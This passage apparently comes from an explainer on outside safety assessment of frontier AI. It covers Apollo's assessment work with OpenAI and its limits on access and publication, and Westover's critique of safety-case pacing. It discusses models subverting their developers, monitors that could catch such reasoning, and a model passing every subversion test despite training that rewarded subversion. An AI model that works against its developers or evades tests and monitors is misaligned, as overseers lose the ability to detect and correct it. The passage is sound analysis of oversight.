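- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs training records to judge the first claim, whereas experiments on a model can provide evidence for the second. A model might pass every test for subversion even though its training had rewarded subversion, so an assessor who sees only the model could miss the danger.

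The assessors will depend on OpenAI in some respects. The company can ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

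Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must use a safety case to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. One objection is that the danger can arise before deployment, for instance if someone steals the company's research. Reviewing training runs as well as releases only partly addresses this, because thieves could still take the research during an approved run.

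His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under strong pressure to let development continue, and a company could keep taking risks with their approval. Better access to the training procedure gives auditors more evidence, but they still don't know how much is enough. An aircraft inspector can compare a program with its written requirements, but nobody has written the requirement that a model "will not work against its developers" precisely enough to test in that way.
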